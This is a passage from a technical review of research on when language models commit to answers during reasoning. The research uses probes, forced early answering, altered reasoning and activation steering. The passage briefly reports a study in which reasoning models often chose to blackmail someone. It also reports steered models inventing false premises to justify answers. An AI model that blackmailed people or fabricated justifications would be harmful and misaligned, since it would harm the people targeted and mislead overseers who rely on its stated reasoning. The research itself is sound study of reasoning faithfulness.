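The comparison is somewhat biased against M, because M changes during a run while F stays the same. Even a predictor given the best single letter for each question would score only 0.577 on M. When Han and colleagues divided each probe's improvement by the largest improvement possible, the result was still much higher for F, at 0.868 against 0.324 for M.

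They could not establish why the order reversed, because the model, task, probe and positions all changed together. They tried to separate these factors by running two models on both tasks, but their attention probes for M did not train reliably on the puzzles, so they could not make a valid comparison. They stress that a probe's failure to train is not evidence that the information is absent.

Han and colleagues also could not show what causes the final answer. Their attempt at steering failed its own check, changing none of 400 answers. In a more exploratory test on the puzzles, they replaced the state just before one candidate's name with the state from just before another's. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in 0.5% of these runs and in 0.3% of runs with no replacement.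 This suggests that the swapped state strongly influenced the next name but had little effect on the final answer. However, they had not fixed in advance how small an effect would count as none.

Their warning applies most directly to probes placed inside the reasoning. Cox and colleagues placed their probes before the reasoning, when the model still has sentences to write before it names an option. Those probes could still be detecting the first words the model is about to write, which can point to the answer. For example, reasoning that opens by noting that nobody had an iPhone in 1945 will probably end by calling the sentence an anachronism. A second probe for those opening words would help show whether the model has settled on an answer or only on how to begin.

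### Readable but unused, and used but unreadable

Even a probe that passes all these tests may detect information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, shows this with prompts such as "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". Qwen2.5-7B has to identify the country to complete the sentence, but never writes its name. At one token, Merin replaced the part of the model's state that encodes the country with the same part from a prompt about another country. The model then gave the other country's capital 79 percentage points more often than after a random swap. At a later token, a probe could identify the country with 92 to 100% accuracy, but replacing the whole state there did not change the answer.

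A probe can also miss an answer that a model already has. Merin took maths word problems and made ten copies of each that differed in a single digit. Any difference between the model's states at the end of these prompts must therefore come from that digit. A probe that compared the copies identified the digit with an average accuracy of 79 to 88% in three of the four models and higher in the fourth. An ordinary probe, which is given one prompt at a time, reached at most 52% even after training on 45,000 questions, although the states contained information about the digit. This is another reason not to take the low AUCs for GPT-OSS 20B as a sign that it had no early answer.

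Every word that Merin varied left a trace of this kind, including the name of a colour in an irrelevant sentence. So when a probe seems to read the result of a calculation, the probe itself may be combining traces of the inputs. To check for this, Merin uses a "copy ceiling", the accuracy a probe reaches when given only the input digits. Only accuracy above this ceiling suggests that the model has combined the inputs.

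In arithmetic, a probe can read parts of a calculation long before the model settles on an answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* found that probes could read the necessary carries from the prompt, and read them better there than in the reasoning text. But the model's favoured answer kept changing during the reasoning, and usually became stably correct only near the end.

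### Defining commitment without a probe

Zhang and colleagues avoid many of these problems by measuring the model's preference directly. At each token of the response, they calculate how likely the model is to continue with each of a fixed set of answers, in wording they have chosen beforehand. For a yes-or-no question,

δ = ln P("yes" wording) − ln P("no" wording)

If the probability is 0.08 for "Verdict: yes" and 0.01 for "Verdict: no", then δ = ln 8 ≈ 2.1, and "yes" has 89% of their combined probability. A negative δ means the model favours "no". Computing δ requires no training, so there are no labels to memorise, and δ reflects the model's preference whether or not that preference is correct.

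Let a* be the answer the model eventually gives and "onset" the first token at which a simple text-matching rule can identify it. The commitment time is the earliest token t before onset for which

- δ at t favours a*,
- |δ| at t is at least a threshold γ, and
- δ favours a* at every later token up to onset.

The lead is the number of tokens from commitment to onset. Zhang and colleagues set γ at 2, so the favoured answer has at least 88% of the shared probability.

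The experiment tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on simple sums. For instance, the model had to say whether four numbers add up to an even total, using a five-line template that ended in a verdict. The table gives the mean lead in tokens, the lead in a repeat with stricter templates, and the accuracy of a simple rule for detecting commitment as it happened.

| Task | Mean lead | Mean lead, stricter templates | Accuracy of the simple rule |
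|---|---|---|---|
| Is the total even? | 17.4 | 3.5 | 52% |
| Same task, reworded prompt | 19.7 | 4.7 | 52% |
| Same task, "affirmative" or "negative" | 17.2 | 4.2 | 51% |
| Is one sum larger than another? | 31.1 | 13.7 | 95% |

The model's preference settled before the verdict in every version. In 8 of the 10 comparison-task runs that ended in a mistake, it had settled on the wrong answer an average of 18.6 tokens before the verdict.

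The shorter leads are hard to interpret. In the original template for the even-total task, the fourth line gives the parity as even or odd and the fifth gives the verdict, so a reader knows the verdict a few tokens before the text-matching rule finds it. If the stricter templates kept this order, a lead of 3.5 tokens might be only the distance between the word "even" and the word "yes".

The last column shows that a confident early preference can be misleading. The simple rule counted the model as committed once |δ| reached 2 and the last few values favoured the same answer. In the even-total task, this happened almost at the first token, about 43 tokens before the verdict. The model already gave one answer at least 88% of the shared probability, but that was its final answer in only 52% of runs. Its preference switched sides about four times per run on average. Zhang and colleagues also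 tuned rules on some runs, and these predicted the final answer in 90 to 100% of other runs, but they mostly triggered well into the response.

The measure also depends on the wording of the answers. When Zhang and colleagues scored only the words "yes" and "no" instead of a full final line, the favoured answer stayed the same at 89–100% of the tokens they checked, depending on the task. So they call δ a preference among specified continuations, and do not claim that the text after commitment has no effect on the answer.

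## How early does the answer stop changing?

Forced answering measures a model's preference without a probe, and an experimenter can repeat it after every sentence of the reasoning text. This gives a sequence of answers, starting with the model's answer before any reasoning and ending with its answer after all of it. If the answer stops changing a third of the way through, the model would have given the same answer without the remaining two-thirds of the text.

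Lanham and colleagues ran a version of this test in 2023, calling it "early answering". They gave a 175-billion-parameter chat model eight multiple-choice tasks and sampled 100 reasoning texts per question. They cut off each text after each sentence in turn and checked whether the model gave the same answer as it did after the full text. The texts averaged only four sentences. On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and agreement between the early and final answers stayed low until the last two sentences.

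To compare tasks, they plotted the share of answers that matched the final one against the share of the reasoning they had kept, and measured the area above the curve. An area of 0 means that the answer never differed from the final one. AQuA scored 0.44 and the easiest science set 0.02. The area was only weakly related to how much reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but the area was 0.26, the second highest of the eight tasks. Reasoning can therefore change many of a model's answers without making them much more accurate overall.

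### Turning forced answers into a sequence

Reasoning models write much longer texts, in which an answer can change many times. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, set out a procedure for following it:

1. Let the model reason to the end, and split the text into sentences R₁ to Rₙ.
2. Go back to the end of each sentence i and force an answer there.
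3. Record the result as Aᵢ. A₀ is the answer with no reasoning, and Aₙ is the answer after the full text.

The last switch is the last place where two neighbouring answers differ:

t* = the largest i for which Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁

If the answer never changes, t* is −1. The number of switches is the number of places where Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁. A brief flip is a change that lasts at most three steps before the earlier answer returns.

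Datta and colleagues treat brief flips as noise and remove them with a smoothing rule, which accepts a new answer only after it has appeared k times in a row. If Sᵢ is the smoothed answer, then

Sᵢ = Aᵢ if the last k answers, up to and including Aᵢ, are all the same; otherwise Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁

Suppose a model gives the answers C, C, B, C, C, D, D, D, and the rule requires two in a row:

| Step i | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
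|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | C | C | B | C | C | D | D | D |
| Smoothed answer | C | C | C | C | C | C | D | D |

The forced answers switch three times, from C to B, back to C, and then to D. The last switch is at index 4, because A₄ is C and A₅ is D. Smoothing removes B, which leaves only the switch from C to D, and moves that switch one step later because D has to appear twice before it counts. Smoothing can therefore make an answer seem to settle earlier, by removing a late flip, or later, by delaying a real change.

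### How often the answer changes

Datta and colleagues applied this to four tasks: multiple-choice questions with four options, maths problems with short numerical answers, writing a search query, and choosing one tool from a list. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, with the smoothed figure second in each cell.

| Task | Runs in which the answer never changes | Average number of switches | Share of the text after the last switch |
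|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 59% / 67% | 3.6 / 0.6 | 36% / 43% |
| Maths | 19% / 24% | 7.2 / 1.6 | 43% / 52% |
| Search query | 54% / 63% | 0.9 / 0.4 | 65% / 45% |
| Tool choice | 98% / 99% | 0.2 / 0.0 | 41% / 57% |

Other models showed much the same pattern. Before smoothing, the answer never changed in 50 to 68% of multiple-choice runs, depending on the model, and in 87 to 99% of tool-choice runs. GPT-OSS 20B kept one answer throughout in only 8 to 10% of its maths runs.

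In the study's headline figures, Qwen3-4B changes its answer in 32% of queries and writes an average of 760 more tokens after the last switch. Both figures are close to the smoothed results. Without smoothing, the answer changes in about 37% of queries, and a little over 500 tokens follow the last switch.

The average of 760 tokens also appears to leave out every run in which the answer never changed. After smoothing, only about a dozen of the 1,000 tool-choice runs contained a switch. In the rest, all of the text comes after the answer settled, so if the average included them, the share of text after that point would be close to 100% for tool choice, but it is 41%. The dozen runs with a switch therefore seem to supply one of the four task averages behind the 760. The figure is best read as a rough guide to runs in which the answer changed.

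Most answers to multiple-choice questions never changed, but the reasoning mattered for the rest. When Qwen3-4B had to answer without reasoning, its accuracy fell by 15 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions and by 60 points on the maths problems.

An unchanging answer is often wrong. Datta and colleagues also ran their test on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. The model's accuracy was 5.2%, but it kept the same answer from start to finish in 39% of runs. Even if all its correct answers came from those runs, the answer was wrong in the great majority of them.

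### The sentence where confidence jumps

A switch counts the same whether the new answer barely leads or has nearly all the probability. Scalena and colleagues therefore follow the model's confidence. They cut the text after each sentence i and record pᵢ, the model's confidence in the answer it then gives, which they read from the first token of that answer. The commitment boundary i* is the sentence that brings the largest rise:

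i* = the i from 1 to n for which pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁ is largest

If the confidences from p₀ to p₅ are 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, the largest rise is 0.65, and the boundary is sentence 3.

This formula finds a boundary in every text, even when confidence climbs evenly, so the size of the jump matters. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. So in most texts, a single sentence raised the model's confidence from low to near its final level.

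The boundary's position depended more on the model than on the task. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13 to 23% of the tokens, while gpt-oss-20b took 43 to 68%. The tasks were two sets of maths problems, a set of logic puzzles and the GPQA-Diamond science questions.

These figures cover only questions on which reasoning helped. Scalena and colleagues kept only runs in which the model failed to answer correctly without reasoning and in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. The study can show where in the text an answer settles, but because of this selection it can't show how often a model has its answer from the start.

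Much of the text before the boundary seems to be real reasoning. In some of gpt-oss-20b's runs on MATH-500, the model was confident of a different answer before it reached its final one. These texts averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. Separate runs on the same problem also tended to pass through the same intermediate guesses. The boundary is hard to spot from the wording, because sentences open with "wait" or "but" about as often after the answer has stopped changing as before.

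Scalena and colleagues then tested whether errors change the answer more often when they come before the boundary than after it. They took gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025, a set of harder competition problems, changed randomly chosen numbers in it by up to 5, and forced an answer immediately afterwards. With 20% of the numbers changed, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when the changes came before the boundary and in 95% when they came after. With 50% changed, it kept its answer in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively.

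The comparison is not quite fair, because the two conditions differ in more than the position of the errors. For errors before the boundary, the model saw only the text up to that point. For errors after it, the model saw the whole text, including the intact working that had led to the answer. Some of the gap may arise because the first condition lacked the later text, which might have repeated the right numbers. Keeping the full text in both conditions would separate the effect of the missing text from the effect of error position.

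At 50%, the later text still has some influence. Errors in it changed the answer in 28% of runs, even though the working before the boundary was intact and would have been enough by itself. One possible reason is that the model had written its answer in the later text and the experimenters happened to change it.

### More than half of the text can come after the answer

Measurements on a newer model give similar or larger shares of reasoning after the answer stops changing. In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) forced an answer from Qwen3.5-9B after every 2,048 tokens of reasoning. An answer counted as fixed from the first check where it matched the final answer and kept matching at every later check. On a hard set of 1,276 problems, 54% of the reasoning tokens came after that point, and on a second set of 2,275 problems, 64% did. In half of all runs, the answer was fixed within the first 36% of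 the reasoning.

Wrong answers also settled early. In runs that ended with a wrong answer, 59% of the tokens came after the answer stopped changing, on both sets of problems. In runs that ended with a correct answer, the figures were 65% and 67%. The model often reached a wrong answer and then kept checking it without changing it.

When interrupted, the model gave its final answer long before the point where a person reading the text would have placed the decision. Lorup also searched for written statements such as "the answer is ..." and took the first one after which every such statement gave the final answer. Only 5 to 11% of the tokens came after that statement.

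Lorup then trained a less wordy version of the model, Concise-9B, mainly on the model's own shortest correct solutions. With a limit of 32,000 reasoning tokens, its accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original's. Of the reasoning tokens it saved, 86% came from the part after the answer was fixed, while the part before that point shrank by only 12%. Its reasoning still contained plenty of checking, since 41% of it on the hard set and 48% on the second set came after the answer was fixed.

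Some of the extra checking was useful. When Lorup let runs that hit the limit continue to 80,000 tokens, Concise-9B solved 25 fewer of the hard problems than the original model. Some long runs also reach a correct answer only after a stretch of reasoning that seemed to change nothing.

### Why the figures differ

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, May 2026) reported that 41 to 52% of reasoning tokens come after the model has reached its final answer, across five models and five tests of maths and science. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (Liu and Wang, 2025) found that the point at which the answer stopped changing varied greatly with the task. The table shows the main results on one scale.

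| Study | Model and task | When the answer counts as settled | Share of the text after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | After its last change | 36%, or 43% smoothed |
| Datta and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, maths | After its last change | 43%, or 52% smoothed |
| Scalena and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B, maths, logic and science | At the largest rise in confidence | 77 to 87% |
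| Scalena and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, same tasks | At the largest rise in confidence | 32 to 57% |
| Lorup | Qwen3.5-9B, two mixed sets | After its last change, checked every 2,048 tokens | 54% and 64% |
| Min and colleagues | Five models, maths and science | The first time it matches the final answer | 41 to 52% |
| Liu and Wang | R1-Qwen-32B, factual recall | After its last change | Most often near 100% |
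| Liu and Wang | R1-Qwen-32B, easier maths | After its last change | Most often about 20% |
| Liu and Wang | R1-Qwen-32B, hardest maths and science | After its last change | Most often about 10% |

The definition alone can make a large difference. If a model's successive answers are D, C, C, D, D, then by Min and colleagues' definition it reached its final answer at step 0, because its first answer was D, and all of the text comes afterwards. By Datta and colleagues' definition, the answer was still changing between steps 2 and 3. The first match can never come later than the last change, so Min and colleagues' share would be at least as large for the same set of runs.

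Liu and Wang's results show the effect of the task most clearly, because they used one model and one definition. Factual questions seldom needed any reasoning text, while answers to the hardest problems usually settled close to the end. Liu and Wang counted sentences, while most other studies counted tokens, which affects the comparison if sentences near the end are longer or shorter than the rest.

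Models also differ in how long they check an answer after finding it. If a model finds its answer in 1,000 tokens and checks it for another 1,000, the answer stops changing halfway through the text, but if the checking takes 4,000 tokens, the answer stops changing a fifth of the way through. Concise-9B's typical answer was fixed 56% of the way through its reasoning, compared with 36% for the model it came from, mostly because its checking was shorter. Changing a model's settings can have a similar effect. When Datta and colleagues raised GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning effort from medium to high, the share of text after the last change of answer on maths problems rose from 25% to 40%.

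Exclusions in two studies also make early settling look rarer than it is. Scalena and colleagues removed the questions that the model could answer correctly at once, the ones on which it would have settled earliest. Lorup kept such questions but did no checks in texts shorter than about 3,000 tokens, and counted those texts as having nothing after the answer. A percentage for "how much reasoning is redundant" therefore means little without the definition, the task, the model and the exclusions.

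### A settled answer is hard to recognise in time

Lorup calculates that Qwen3.5-9B could have kept all its answers with 35 to 44% of the tokens if each run had stopped once the answer had settled. But that point is known only after the run is over. Stopping as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed used about the same number of tokens on the hard set, but accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points.

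Liu and Wang tried a similar rule, checking for agreement after each sentence. R1-Qwen-32B's accuracy rose from 35.0% to 38.4% on factual questions but fell from 73.3% to 13.3% on the competition problems of AIME 2024.

Min and colleagues tested such rules. The first time three forced answers in a row agreed, the answer was wrong in 64% of cases, averaged over their models and tests. More than half of those wrong answers came from runs that later reached the right one. High confidence was a somewhat better guide. The first answer with a confidence above 0.95 was wrong 44% of the time, and the model later corrected 42% of those errors. An answer can therefore be both confident and stable for several steps while the model is still working on the problem.

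Hidden states offer a better signal. Datta and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict whether the current forced answer would match the final one, and stopped the model when the probe's confidence was high enough. On multiple-choice questions, this saved Qwen3-4B 483 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Stopping at random saved a similar number of tokens (513) but lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. The hidden state therefore carries some information about whether an answer will change. Part of that information may be about how hard the question is, since answers to easy questions rarely change.

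A simpler way to check how much of the reasoning an answer needs is to cut the text off at fixed points. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, using a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. Of the problems the model had originally solved, it still solved over 90% with the first three-quarters of the text, about 75% with the first half, and nearly 50% with the first quarter. They conclude that later steps contribute little, but cutting the text in half lost about a quarter of the correct answers, so the second half was still necessary in many runs.

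### What a forced answer can reveal

Cutting the reasoning short may create a choice the model had not made. A multiple-choice format has no option for "undecided", so a model that assigns probabilities of 28, 26, 24 and 22% to the four options still produces a letter. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that their closing phrase pushes the model to commit to an answer it might have reconsidered. Their confidence threshold filters out some of these weak choices, but a plain count of switches includes them all.

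Interrupting a model can also change an answer that was already settled, as happened when Afzal and colleagues stopped one just before the end of its text. The wording of the interruption matters too. Han, Huang and colleagues told the model, in its own voice, that it had enough information to answer, which could make it more willing to guess.

A correct forced answer may mean only that the model can work out the rest from the text so far without writing more steps. Suppose a model multiplying 24 by 17 has written that the result is 240 + 168. If an experimenter stops it there and asks for the answer, it will probably give 408. But it may have done the addition only when it had to answer, in which case forced answering would place the decision one step too early. That error could noticeably shift the result for a short text, though it hardly matters over a long derivation.

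Some agreement also arises by chance. With four options, a random guess matches the final answer a quarter of the time. Chance is unlikely to produce the same letter at dozens of points in a row, unless the model has a default, such as choosing A whenever it is unsure. It is a much bigger problem for a measure based on the first match. If a model guessed at random after each of its first five sentences, at least one guess would match the final answer with probability

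1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76

Only one of Min and colleagues' five tests is multiple-choice, so matches on the other four are harder to get by luck. None of these studies reports how often the forced answers would match the final answer of an unrelated run, which would directly estimate chance agreement.

Different open-ended answers can also be mistaken for the same answer. For maths problems, Datta and colleagues recorded only the most probable next token. Scalena and colleagues note that for Qwen3-14B, the numbers 49, 40 and 420 all begin with the token "4", so a change from one to another can go unnoticed. They discarded runs with such collisions, about 9% overall, but the rate for Gemma on AIME 2025 was 57%, which would leave only 39 of its 90 runs. For search queries, Datta and colleagues counted two queries as the same if a separate model judged their meanings similar enough. Queries about the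 same question naturally resemble each other, which may explain some of the stability on that task.

Of the measures here, only a sequence of answers that never changes (t* = −1) suggests that the model had its answer before it began, rather than settling on it partway through the text. This happened in 59% of Qwen3-4B's multiple-choice runs and 19% of its maths runs.

Even those percentages may overstate how often the answer was settled in advance, because each sequence of forced answers comes from a single reasoning text. In the invented chemistry example, the forced answer might be B at every step of the three texts that end in B, even though other texts from the same prompt end in A or C. Repeating the test on many texts per question would reveal such cases.

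## Does the answer flip when the early signal or the reasoning is altered?

Probes and forced answers can show that a model has an answer early, but they show little about what that answer depends on. To find out, researchers either replace the reasoning text while keeping the prompt the same, or alter the hidden states that seem to carry the early answer, and then check whether the model's answer changes.

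### Replacing the reasoning

Cox and colleagues tried both alterations on their five chat models and four yes-or-no tasks. To test the effect of the reasoning, they took 50 questions for each model and task that the model had answered correctly. In one version, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and the words "So the best answer is:". In another, they had GPT-5 make small edits to the reasoning, such as adding a negation, so that it pointed to the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the share of answers that changed, from the model with the lowest share to the one with the highest.

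| Task | Ellipsis | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2 to 14% | 52 to 78% |
| Social Chemistry | 0 to 2% | 10 to 38% |
| Sports Understanding | 10 to 52% | 16 to 54% |
| Logical Deduction | 0 to 20% | 18 to 40% |

The ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The misleading text changed more than half of the answers on Anachronisms for every model, even though the models hardly needed reasoning on that task.

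The two results are compatible because the model's answer depends on both the question and the reasoning. As a simplification, suppose each adds to a score, and the model answers "yes" if the total is positive. The question contributes +2 and the model's own reasoning +3. If an ellipsis replaces the reasoning, the total is still +2, so the answer stays "yes". If a misleading text worth −3 replaces it, the total is −1 and the answer becomes "no". The question can therefore be enough to settle the answer by itself and still be outweighed by an opposing argument. Jo suggests something similar for the car-wash question, where "walk" may be a default that long reasoning occasionally overrides.

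As with other forced answers, the model may work out its answer only when it reaches the closing phrase. This could explain why none of Qwen 2.5 3B's 50 answers on Logical Deduction changed, even though the probe predicted its answers on that task poorly (AUC 0.690).

The ellipsis can also make a model less accurate. Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its answers on Sports Understanding. Each question has only two options, so every change from a correct answer is a mistake, and the model got fewer than half of these questions right. It had scored 77.8% on the whole test set when told to answer without reasoning, which suggests that the ellipsis disrupted its answers. The worked examples also differed between the two tests, because they included reasoning only in the ellipsis test.

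### Following the argument or copying the last line

When misleading text changes a model's answer, the model may have followed the text's argument or just repeated the last answer in the text. Garcia (2026) shows in *The Last Word Often Wins* that this copying can dominate the results of a common experiment, in which researchers insert errors into part of a worked solution and measure how far accuracy falls.

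Garcia gave Qwen 2.5 3B the worked solutions that come with GSM8K, which usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Errors in the last third of a solution cut the model's accuracy from 97% to 21%, while errors in the first or middle third had no effect. Most of that drop came from the sentence that stated the answer, rather than from the reasoning steps before it. When Garcia deleted only that sentence, errors in the last third lowered accuracy from 96% to 92%. The drop shrank about 19-fold, from 76 percentage points to 4, though the exact ratio is uncertain because the 4-point drop is a net loss of only 12 questions out of 300.

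A second experiment varied the reasoning and the final line separately. The table gives Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy, with 300 questions in each cell.

| | Correct final line | Wrong final line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong reasoning | 95% | 2% |

Wrong reasoning lowered the score by only 5 points when the final line was correct, but a wrong final line lowered it by 60 points when the reasoning was correct. Qwen 2.5 7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it came at the end of the solution and 2% of the time when it came in a header before the question.

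Larger models were less prone to following a wrong final line. When the reasoning was sound but the final line was wrong, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the wrong answer every time, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5 32B 1% of the time. Size is not the only factor, since the newer Qwen3-14B followed the wrong line 48% of the time.

The models that Cox and colleagues used are all small enough to be at risk of copying a stated answer, but the misleading texts did not state one. The researchers told GPT-5 to cut the reasoning off before any comment on the answer and not to state the new answer. This rules out the simplest form of copying, but in a yes-or-no task, the last line of an argument can almost give the answer without containing the word "yes" or "no".

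Garcia also tested whether models have the answer early when they write their own solutions. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote solutions to 200 GSM8K problems, and Garcia made it answer after each step. It was right 2% of the time after the first step and 56% of the time after the whole solution, so under 4% of its correct answers were available after one step. The figure for Qwen 2.5 7B was 4.1%. Garcia concludes that these models compute the answer as they write, even though they defer to a stated answer when they read a finished solution. The evidence is convincing for correct answers to school maths problems. But the test would miss a model that settled early on a wrong answer, and it provides little evidence about yes-or-no questions that a model can answer from memory.

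A model forced to answer at once also has no chance to correct a mistake. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) corrupted one reasoning step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue writing. The error carried through to the answer in 22% of cases on MMLU and 41% on BBH, a set of harder reasoning tasks. A small reasoning model corrected itself more often than the ordinary chat models. Flip rates from chat models that must answer at once may therefore overstate how often a bad step changes a reasoning model's answer.

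Artificial edits to the reasoning can also understate how much an answer depends on it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning models in a scenario where they often choose to blackmail someone. Inserting handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns usually had little effect. When the researchers instead resampled the model at the same point until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning itself, the effects were much larger, and in some cases the blackmail was eliminated entirely. The inserted sentences often fit the surrounding text badly, and the model ignored them or soon wrote something that overrode them.

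### Pushing the model along the answer direction

For steering, Cox and colleagues used the direction w from their probe. At the layer where the probe worked best, they changed the hidden state of every token t after the prompt:

h̃ₜ = hₜ + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The experiments used strengths from 2 to 20 on questions the model had answered correctly, always pushing towards the wrong answer.

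The control was a random vector r of the same length, at right angles to w:

r · w = 0 and ‖r‖ = ‖w‖

In the earlier two-number example, w was (2, −1), and the state (1, 3) had a probe score of −0.14, on the "no" side. Adding 2w gives (5, 1), which scores 0.79. The control vector (1, 2) has the same length as w, and adding twice the control vector to the original state gives (3, 7), which scores −0.06. Both changes move the state equally far, but only adding 2w moves it to the "yes" side.

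Steering along w flipped more answers than the random control pushes did for every model and task. The control still flipped many answers, and its flip rate generally levelled off at around 50% as the pushes grew stronger. A model guessing between two options without regard to the question would also change its answer half the time, so a 50% flip rate under strong steering is not evidence that the model uses w to choose its answer. The relevant measure is how many more answers steering along w flips than the control does. This gap was widest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, because random pushes disturbed these larger models less.

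Very strong pushes also produced text with no readable answer. Cox and colleagues excluded these responses from the flip rate and ended most series early because of them. The results at high strengths therefore cover only responses with a readable answer.

On the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B, steering had almost no effect beyond that of the control, even on Anachronisms, where the probe had worked well. This fits the suggestion by Cox and colleagues that reasoning models decide more as they write. The early state may still influence the answer, since steering at a different layer or with a more complex intervention might have worked. But a direction can predict a model's answers well even when steering along it barely changes them.

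### How the reasoning accommodates the new answer

When steering produced a wrong answer, Cox and colleagues had a second model, GPT-5-mini, judge whether the reasoning contained a false premise and whether the conclusion followed.

In the first pattern, called confabulation, the model invents a premise that supports the new answer. Under steering, one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then accepted an implausible sentence about him. In the second pattern, non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow. Asked to judge the statement that limes are the cheapest fruit at a stand, one model correctly wrote that they are the cheapest and then called the statement implausible.

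Both patterns occurred, but incoherence was more common. In a random sample of 200 flipped answers, the judge labeled 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment. Another 108 were incoherent, with a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow from it. The judge labeled the other five sound, which must be a mistake, since their answers were wrong. When it classified the same 200 again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time. Incoherent cases became more common as the push got stronger, so the milder pushes provide better evidence.

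Cox and colleagues interpret w as a general concept such as implausibility. They argue that the invented premises are evidence against a general breakdown, because a model has to reason fairly well to choose a falsehood that supports its conclusion. They also consider whether w changes only the content of the reasoning, which then determines the answer. They cite cases like the limes as evidence against this, because the answer changed even though the reasoning still supported the old one.

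The limes argument is weaker than it looks because the steering continued while the model wrote its final answer. It could have changed "plausible" to "implausible" directly, whatever the model had decided earlier. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this. They claim only that w affects the answer and is available before the reasoning, and they take no position on whether steering changes a decision the model had already made.

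### Steering a decision to use a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues ran a similar study on reasoning models. They gave Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B a request and a list of tools, and the models had to decide whether to call one. The requests came from two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. In When2Call, the right response may be a tool call, a direct answer, a question about missing information or an admission that no tool fits. From BFCL, the researchers combined simple requests that a tool can handle with requests for which the available tools are irrelevant.

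Probes were trained to predict the decision from the hidden state at several points. Just before the first reasoning token, the best probes had an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. GPT-OSS 20B showed the same pattern. The early probe's prediction matched that of a probe at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

Much of this may be predictable from the prompt alone. Some When2Call prompts list no tools, and the two halves of the BFCL set differ in whether the tools suit the request. Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report a text-only baseline, which would measure how much can be predicted from the prompt.

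The AUC dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and rose to nearly 1 by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that thinking introduces uncertainty before the model settles again. A simpler possibility is that the dip comes from a change in which token the probe reads. Before the reasoning, it always reads the same kind of token, the end of the prompt. At 5%, it reads whatever word falls there, often in the middle of a sentence that restates the request. The state at that word may mostly serve to produce the next word, as in the puzzles of Han and colleagues, while the model can still use the decision from the states of earlier tokens.

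To steer the model, Esakkiraja and colleagues built a vector as Cox and colleagues did, from the states before runs with and without a tool call. They added or subtracted it while the model read the prompt and while it generated its response, using 100 new examples for each direction. The table gives the share of decisions that flipped at the strongest setting. Thinking cannot be switched off in GLM-Z1-9B.

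| Model and benchmark | Call suppressed, thinking on | Call suppressed, thinking off | Call induced, thinking on | Call induced, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 18% | 62% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 20% | 53% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | n/a | 21% | n/a |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | n/a | 79% | n/a |

As a control, they steered with a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task. It flipped no decisions, so the flips in the table depend on the vector's direction, not just its size.

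Steering flipped Qwen3-4B's decisions more often with thinking on than off. If the early state fixed the decision and the reasoning merely justified it, thinking should barely change how often decisions flip. The reasoning may amplify the steering, because a slightly biased sentence leads to a more biased one. Or the total steering may be much larger with thinking on, because it is applied to each of the several hundred extra tokens. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, but in both, what happens after the reasoning starts matters to the decision.

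The length of the original reasoning also suggests that steering works best on decisions that were already difficult for the model. For both models, on both benchmarks and in both steering directions, the decisions that flipped had longer original reasoning than those that held. When steering pushed Qwen3-4B toward tool calls on When2Call, the original reasoning averaged 420 tokens for decisions that flipped and 158 for those that held.

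Steering usually made the reasoning longer, even when it didn't change the decision. In one example, a user asked about the weather in Quintana Roo, and Qwen3-4B called the weather tool with or without steering. With steering, its reasoning was 3.57 times as long because it kept returning to whether the tool accepted states as well as cities.

### Inventing a reason to call a tool

Two other models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each steered response with the original and assigned it to one of six categories:

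- seamless divergence, a fluent argument for a different action;
- confabulated support, which relies on invented facts, values or wishes of the user;
- constraint override, which mentions an obstacle and then dismisses it on weak grounds;
- inflated deliberation, with much more hedging and re-evaluation;
- decision instability, in which the argument changes direction;
- no meaningful difference.

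The judges agreed on 62% to 93% of responses, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. Two judges who chose evenly at random would agree about one time in six.

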